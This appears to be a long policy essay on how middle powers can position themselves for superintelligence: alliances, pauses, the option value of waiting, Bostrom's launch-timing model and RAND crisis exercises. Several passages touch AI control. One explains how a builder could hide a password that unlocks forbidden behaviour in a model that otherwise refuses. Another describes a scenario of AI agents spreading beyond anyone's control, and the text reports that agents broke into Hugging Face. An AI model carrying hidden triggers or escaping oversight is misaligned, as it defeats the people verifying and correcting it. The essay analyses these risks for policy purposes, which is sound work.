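Pressing for a halt also uses up bargaining power. If the Netherlands threatens to withhold chipmaking machines unless America stops, it can't easily offer the same machines in return for access to American AI. Forethought recommends that middle powers demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but expects Washington to refuse if the risk of losing control of AI looks low. In Britain, more than a hundred members of the two houses of parliament had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI by December 2025, but that is a much smaller step than a government threatening an ally.

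### Siding with a superpower

An ally commits to one superpower's technology and gets access, investment and protection in return. Chatham House calls the United Arab Emirates the best example. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project, and used its money and energy resources to obtain advanced models and a large computing site. These benefits depend on America remaining willing and able to provide them. Chatham House advises allies to write down the terms, including when either side may suspend them, and to keep enough expertise at home to be able to leave the alliance.

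Critics call it a "Vassal's Wager" when a state backs a stronger ally in a race to superintelligence, and they expect the strategy to fail. They argue that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, access to the best AI will decide nearly everything, and that the race will then end in one of three ways: one side dominates everyone, someone loses control of the AI, or the losing side starts a major war. The weaker ally does well only if its patron wins, keeps control and avoids the war. Even then, it has no protection if the patron later takes its territory or overrules its government.

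Suppose the patron has a 60 percent chance of winning the race, an 80 percent chance of keeping control of its superintelligence and an 80 percent chance of avoiding a ruinous war, each given the ones before. The ally then has a 38 percent chance of reaching the point where its patron's goodwill matters. But a neutral country would also suffer from a loss of control or a nuclear war, so these two risks matter little to the choice between alliance and neutrality, unless the alliance makes disaster more likely by supplying the race with chips or by turning the ally's data centres into targets. The two risks are a better argument for trying to stop the race.

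Forethought agrees with the critics about the danger. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States could end up with 99 percent of world output. But it thinks America will need help before then, because nobody knows whether America or China would build superintelligence first, or which would build robots and factories faster afterwards. It advises middle powers to use that period to trade their support against China for equal access to frontier AI, including for their armed forces. It also advises them to host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies, build factories and robots, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have.

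The United States has reason to bargain for these countries' support only if they might withdraw it, so Forethought recommends that they be willing to turn to China, and even sell it chipmaking equipment, if the United States refuses. Some countries could threaten this more convincingly than others. A Gulf state could plausibly buy Chinese systems. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, partly for protection against China, so carrying out the threat might be worse for them than accepting American terms. China would also be no more bound by its promises than the United States if it won.

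Allies also get the least access when they need it most. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power which expects a decisive military advantage from AI will guard its systems closely from third parties. Forethought's most drastic answer is for allies to demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if America broke the deal. That would make the promise of access more believable, but it would also give allies the means to commit the sabotage that American planners are trying to prevent.

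### A superintelligence that refuses to conquer

Forethought proposes a second safeguard in case allies lose their economic and military weight. Before that happens, it says, allies should insist that American superintelligence be built to refuse to crush them. America could still grow as rich as it liked, and its allies' citizens could be rich and free even if their countries were economically insignificant. Washington would give up only the option of conquering its allies, which it presumably doesn't want. In return, it would get their cooperation and have less reason to fear sabotage. Delaney suggested a similar rule to reassure China.

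An ally that accepted this promise would need to check several different things.

- *That the model really refuses.* Inspectors could try to make it help with an attack. If it refused 10,000 times out of 10,000, they could be 95 percent confident that it would agree to fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar requests. Someone who made a million requests might still succeed 300 times. A builder could also hide a password that unlocked the forbidden behaviour. A random string of twenty letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, so inspectors would never find it by guessing.
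- *That the approved model is the one in use.* A cryptographic fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed its parameters, provided inspectors could check every machine that ran it.
- *That no other superintelligence exists.* This requires a search for secret training, with all the problems of inspecting chips under a treaty.
- *That the rule covers the right cases.* The model would have to decide whether a blockade, a ruinous tariff or a rigged election counted as crushing a country. It might also design weapons for defence that human officers later used for conquest.
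- *That nobody can get round it.* Americans could retrain the model, switch it off, build a stronger one, or send the army to destroy its data centres.

Forethought compares the last of these to predicting who would win a civil war between the AI and the people trying to overrule it. For the promise to be fully binding, the United States would have to hand military and political power to a machine permanently, which Forethought concedes might seem insane to Americans.

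A fully binding promise would also require humans to give up control of the AI, which most AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. If the AI's training had gone slightly wrong, nobody could fix it. An ally would have to decide whether it feared American conquest more than an uncorrectable mistake, and many would trust the Americans.

Allies therefore can't verify such a promise with anything like today's methods, and a complete version may be undesirable even if they could. A weaker version could still help. Forethought suggests that allies begin by asking to see the rules that powerful government AIs follow, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. If America later had to retrain its systems openly before it could threaten an ally, the ally would get some warning. Physical arrangements are easier to check. A host government can see that a data centre is on its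 territory and can cut the power, although this matters only if America can't do without that data centre.

### What governments have done so far

By December 2026, middle powers had spent money on several of these strategies at once, mostly in amounts far too small to build a frontier model.

The European Union announced InvestAI in February 2025, a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing sites called gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, about half from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028. The Commission also proposed a law in June 2026 that would let public bodies consider more than price when buying cloud and AI services.

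Negele and Juijn argue in a report, reissued in May 2026, that this is not enough. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, and find that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They recommend that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It would consider how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep the peace. They also find that the EU's present strategies aren't integrated enough to deal with AGI, which is a reason to order another report, even if that sounds like a weak response to an emergency. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, about two years before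 the EU's planned AI gigafactories are due to open.

Britain has tried to build some capacity of its own while staying close to the United States. In January 2025 the government promised to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in its June spending review it set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. Britain's most distinctive asset is the AI Security Institute, whose expertise has earned it early access to American models. The Trump administration showed in September 2026 that it could interrupt that access.

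India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to processors and supports Indian-language models. It focuses mainly on the use of AI by India's very large population, which is sensible if cheap models stay good.

South Korea is investing more relative to its size. Its president proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's amount. It also has its national model project, its memory-chip industry and a place in Pax Silica, so it is pursuing three of the six strategies at once.

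The UAE has mostly used investment to gain access to the American AI system. In March 2025, the White House announced a ten-year Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, covering AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. Two months later, the two governments agreed on a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. The $1.4 trillion is a pledge across all these industries, so it isn't comparable to other countries' public AI budgets.

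The European, British, Indian and South Korean sums total about $21 billion, spread over different periods. Five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The four governments are buying computing capacity, experience and some protection against being cut off. These would be most useful if the frontier premium stays small.

### How the strategies fare in each world

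A country can combine some of these strategies. Fast adoption is compatible with almost all of the others, and a country that controls a chokepoint gains more from both an alliance and a coalition. A close alliance with Washington is hard to combine with joining other countries to build a rival model or campaigning for a halt, since either could lead Washington to withdraw the access the ally gets in return. The table rates each strategy by what it would probably achieve for a middle power that started before it knew which scenario would occur.

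| Strategy | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own or pooled frontier model | Wasteful, because cheap models are good enough | Wasteful, and soon out of date | Possible, with years to catch up | Very valuable if finished in time, which is unlikely |
| Supply-chain chokepoint | Profitable, with little need for leverage | Profitable, with some leverage | Strong position for long contracts | Strongest early on, and may fade quickly |
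| Alliance with a superpower | Adds little to ordinary trade | Helps with chips and investment | Can secure a higher tier | Perhaps the only way to get access, with little protection later |
| Fast adoption | The best choice | Essential | Limited by what suppliers allow | Brings gains but makes a cut-off more painful |
| Coalition of middle powers | Useful for standards and lower prices | Often too slow | Good for collective bargaining | Useful only if it already controls something scarce |
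| Pressure for a halt | Little reason to try | Hard to enforce, because many states can build close copies | Time to negotiate, but less urgency | Most needed and hardest to achieve |

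## Deciding under time pressure and uncertainty

Advisers tell governments to hurry for three reasons. Superintelligence may be close, a country's bargaining power may shrink as the leaders in AI get further ahead, and some useful projects, such as chip factories, take years to build. Each reason can apply without the others. A Dutch government that thought superintelligence was thirty years off might still want to use its control over chipmaking machines now, before another country learns to make them. A government that expected superintelligence next spring would have no reason to start a chip factory, because it couldn't finish in time.

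### Forecasts and lead times

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* cites Dario Amodei as writing that a "country of geniuses in a data center" may arrive in late 2026 or a few years later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will have built its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent, The Decoder reported in May. In July the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts in April and May, the median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

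Some of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from differing definitions. The institute defines AGI as AI that can outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, which is a much harder test than the one for weakly general AI. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. The people who expect AGI soonest run companies that profit from excitement about AI, though they also see unreleased models before anyone else.

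A government can work out the latest date to start building by subtracting construction time from these forecast dates. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Each cell of the table gives the latest start date for the slowest projects, then for the fastest.

| If AGI arrives in | Start a chip factory by | Start a data centre by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | February 2022 to February 2026 | February 2023 to May 2027 |
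| October 2032 | April 2026 to April 2030 | April 2027 to July 2031 |
| Mid-2050 | January 2044 to January 2048 | January 2045 to April 2049 |

If the earliest date is right, it is already too late for a new chip factory and nearly too late for a data centre. If the experts' median is right, nobody needs to break ground for almost twenty years. The choice is live mainly for dates in the early 2030s. (Arrival isn't a strict deadline either, since chips would presumably still be useful the day after.)

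A median date also makes a poor deadline, because there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before it. A government that wants a 90% chance of being ready in time has to plan for a much earlier date, and published forecasts vary even more on early dates than on median ones.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a government gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. Suppose a programme costs 10 if it starts now. It yields 100 if AI progress is fast, which has a 20 percent chance, and nothing otherwise. Starting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average.

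The government could instead wait until it knows how fast progress is, and pay for the programme only if it is needed. Starting late is more expensive, so suppose it costs 25. If late action yields a benefit of Y, waiting is worth 0.2 × (Y − 25), which is more than the 10 from starting now only if Y is above 75. Waiting is therefore better if delay reduces the programme's benefit by less than a quarter. Waiting is worth 15 if late action still yields the full 100, but only 7 if it yields 60.

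The answer changes quickly with the chance of fast progress.

| Chance of fast progress | Value of starting now | Waiting is better if late action yields more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 25 |
| 20% | 10 | 75 |
| 30% | 20 | 92 |
| 40% | 30 | 100 |

If the chance is 40 percent or higher, waiting is no better than starting now, even if delay does no harm to the programme, because the average cost of acting late (0.4 × 25 = 10 at 40 percent) is at least as high as the cost of starting now. Two officials who put the chance at 10 and 40 percent should therefore disagree about when to start, even if they agree about everything else.

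This example also assumes that the government notices fast progress in time. Suppose it sometimes misses the signs and does nothing. Even if late action yields the full 100, waiting beats starting now only if the government notices at least two times out of three. AI companies do much of their work in private, so a government that can't test their models has less reason to wait.

A government can often take a middle option that costs less than starting now but leaves it better prepared than waiting. It might spend 2 now on planning permission and a grid connection for a data centre it may never build. If this raises the yield of late action from 60 to 90, the plan is worth 0.2 × 65 − 2 = 11, slightly better than starting now and much better than waiting unprepared. Sytsma recommends such "prepositioned options" because the time for a useful response may be shorter than a normal policy cycle.

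By this reasoning, decisions are urgent if they are easy to reverse and slow to take effect, or if they use bargaining power a country is about to lose. Urgent decisions include securing laboratories, training people to test models, reserving sites with enough electricity, and negotiating access while the country still has something the leaders in AI need. Nationalising AI companies, starting a crash programme or attacking a rival's data centre can wait longer. These steps are expensive and hard to undo, and whether to take them depends on facts that should become clearer.

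An agreement to halt AI development is harder to time. A halt works best before models can automate AI research, so governments can't put it off indefinitely, but an unnecessary halt could mean losing decades of benefits. In the meantime, governments could develop ways to verify a halt, since this takes years and doesn't commit anyone to using them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a more radical form of waiting, in which governments ignore everything for now except making superintelligence safe. If superintelligence does what people want, they could ask it to solve most of the problems it creates. Waiting is reasonable for questions such as how to divide the resources of other planets, but it doesn't work for deciding who will control superintelligence, because somebody will already control it by the time anyone can ask it for advice.

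### The case against haste

States have raced against rivals who weren't racing. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. One intelligence estimate was that it could have 500 by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets then built up their own forces, and a real arms race began.

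The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, Allied investigators learned that Germany was far from building one. The project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience. There has also been a false alarm in AI. In 1983, the Pentagon's DARPA began spending about $1 billion on machine intelligence, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Neither country got the intelligent machines it had hoped for.

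Urgency also affects who gets heard. O'Shaughnessy warned in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that treating AI as a security emergency moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little or no voice. He also feared that talk of superintelligence would justify very costly policies and distract from harms that existing systems already cause. As an example, he cited promises that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. Newer models no longer have some of the technical weaknesses he listed, but his point about how governments behave in emergencies doesn't depend on them.

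The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because people need time to find uses for an invention and reorganise their work around it. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan describes the transformative effects as happening "over decades". If they are right, drastic measures to control superintelligence would do harm and prevent nothing. They want governments to make society more resilient and to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal in itself.

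The option example shows why reducing uncertainty could be worth paying for. If the government knew for certain how fast progress would be before spending its 10, its expected gain would rise from 10 to 0.2 × 90 = 18. The information would be worth 8, nearly as much as the programme costs.

But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome and don't give probabilities for the others. In the example, the median outcome is slow progress, and starting now is still worthwhile. A government could therefore agree with them about what will probably happen and still prepare for something else. The blogger oliviahelens makes a similar point in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but doesn't think this is the most important question.

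Governments have also underestimated how soon a rival would have a weapon. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that demands proof of a rival's programme may not get it until the weapon is finished, when it is too late to prevent it.

Whether governments get proof of the danger in time depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks gradual progress would make the dangers visible. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but closer to superintelligence they could look at what existing systems do. He therefore thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume. But if progress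 suddenly accelerated, the first laboratory to set off a loop of AI self-improvement could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals. Waiting for proof is a good policy if progress is gradual but a very bad one if it is sudden, and governments don't know which to expect.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Most advice about timing starts from what a state wants, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive now will die within some decades.

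His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of disaster, launching immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

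The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom adds the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of disaster today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. The table applies the formula to several cases.

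| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work is fast, a short delay provides most of the risk reduction that waiting can offer. If it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk while 2.5 percent of people die each year, so launching is the better choice in the model even at a 50 percent risk of extinction. Long delays make sense only when the pace of safety work is between these extremes or when the risk is very high.

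Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study the system and use it in their research. He expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months, then perhaps another year of good progress before the easier problems run out. In most of these cases, he recommends developing such a system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

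In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers test the system as they improve it. The best launch date then depends on the test results, and is earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Being able to adjust the date is another example of option value, which exists only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when the system fails.

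*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies when a developer with a 12-month lead should use it to pause. During the pause, the developer moves research compute to safety, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If the pause comes late, stronger models make the safety research more productive, and the results have less time to go out of date. But by then the developer has already taken some of the dangerous steps that the knowledge could have made safer. Neither an early nor a late pause is best in every case.

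Pauses can also backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one that they need. A pause that exempts national security could move AI research into the military. Bostrom prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no enforcement and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He points out that such a pause would currently last only a few months, since no developer has a longer lead than that.

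The most important assumption in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the interests of people not yet born are left out. In 2003 he counted them and put safety far ahead of speed. He has not changed his mind about the danger. In his foreword to the version he posted online, he says that he had planned to analyse future generations too but set that aside to save space, and that other factors also matter to the best timing overall. The paper endorses no policy.

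Among living people, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay. But Bostrom, like Jones, treats a chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of the same fraction of people. He accepts in a footnote that his risk figure could represent either.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that people care about their descendants, and that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody takes such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. One reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the interests of living people could be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful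 to know what that part implies. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a government that used the paper to justify a fast launch would also need an argument for ignoring the other parts of that moral view.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) asks a similar question about humanity as a whole. Its rule is to delay launch for as long as waiting raises the odds of a safe launch faster than it raises the odds that something else ends civilisation first. Binder was surprised to find that launching with a risk of a few percent could be rational. He also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, which is worrying if elderly heads of state will make the decision.

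### Eight possible worlds

Bostrom's formula requires numbers that no government has. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, and none were confident that they could predict AI's future or that anyone knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

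One response to uncertainty is to plan for several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the American government, do this in the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or stay uneven and hit limits for a while? Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier? The possible answers combine into eight worlds, each with different advice for Washington.

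| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What Washington should consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | A new Manhattan Project, very strict export controls, talks on loss of control |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Guarding the lead and going slowly enough to stay safe |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Racing defensively and preparing the country for attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Holding back, or using a brief lead to build defences |
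| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Steady research, industrial policy and wide adoption |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Using a comfortable lead for medicine and education |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spreading American systems abroad, perhaps as open source |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Competing on deployment, as with 5G networks |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick which of eight possible worlds they think is most likely and test every policy against it. They would then check what each policy would do in the most dangerous worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much harm it would do if their first guess was wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and the National Security Council would test American policy against all eight. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change, such as how quickly rivals copy new models, and revise the odds of each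 world.

The method is very good at exposing hidden assumptions. For example, people who want a Manhattan Project usually assume World 1. But the evidence in late 2026 looks closer to World 4 or 8, since rivals catch up within months and there is little public sign of a crash programme in Beijing.

Planners can easily misjudge the odds of a combination. Suppose a planner gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance, hard catch-up 40 percent and a Chinese race 30 percent. If the three are independent, World 1, which requires all three, has a 2.4 percent chance. But they probably aren't independent. If superintelligence would raise the other two chances to 70 and 80 percent, World 1 has an 11 percent chance, nearly five times as high.

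A policy can also change which world a country is in. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China's choice depends partly on American actions, so if Washington starts a Manhattan Project as a precaution in World 2, it might bring about World 1. The grid also leaves out whether anyone can control superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman would add an axis for beneficial and dangerous superintelligence once it appears to be within reach, but Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing already depends on whether it can be controlled. The grid's advice is also for the United States, and Carnegie's four scenarios are more useful for middle powers.

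### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND thinks governments will probably make much of their AI policy in response to emergencies, whatever they plan beforehand, and it has been simulating some. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the American president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players face a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, recommend a response, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse. Notetakers record which judgements the decisions depended on and what the players wished they had.

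*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. In it, intelligence agencies report that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has passed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it made relations with China less stable and meant bypassing normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. How much time players thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI, so disagreements about the definition led to disagreements about what to tell the president.

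The Robot Insurgency exercise is a better test of acting without knowing the facts. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it in a second *Infinite Potential* report. The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and utilities and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, with no clear culprit. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading around the world.

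The right response depended on who was to blame. If China had attacked, players wanted to mobilise and deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, and a wrong guess in the first week might have started a war with the country whose help they needed. They also found that they didn't know which systems the government could switch off, or how.

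They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from the companies.

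These exercises are weak evidence of what governments would do, though better evidence of what officials don't know. The groups were small, RAND chose the players, and the scenarios assumed dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely. The rogue agents in the scenarios do seem less far-fetched now than in early 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face.

### Measures that several camps support

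People who disagree about whether to race, deter or stop still recommend some of the same preparations.

| Measure | Some of its supporters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test frontier models quickly | Narayanan and Kapoor (to reduce uncertainty), players in both RAND exercises | The best people work for the companies |
| Infrastructure that can survive a large cyberattack | Sullivan and Feldman, Smith and colleagues' players | Expensive, and mostly in private hands |
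| Better protection of model parameters against theft | Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues, Sullivan and Feldman | Could look like preparation for a bid for dominance |
| Knowing where advanced chips are | Hendrycks and colleagues, MIRI | A list of chips is also a list of targets |
| Ways to talk to rivals and identify attackers | Mueller, Sullivan and Feldman, Smith and colleagues' players | Rivals may lie, and evidence may come late |
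| Plans written before a crisis | Sytsma, Sullivan and Feldman, Smith and colleagues' players | Plans go out of date quickly |

Most of these measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. For example, a hospital that can survive an attack by rogue AI agents can also survive one by ordinary criminals. The measures are also cheap compared with a crash programme or a decades-long halt, and they make waiting safer because a government is more likely to notice when the facts change.

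Some of these "no-regret" measures still carry risks. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise worried about the economic damage from their own emergency measures, and some asked how remote shutdown switches in millions of products would affect security and civil rights. Hackers could use switches meant for stopping rogue machines to shut down working ones.
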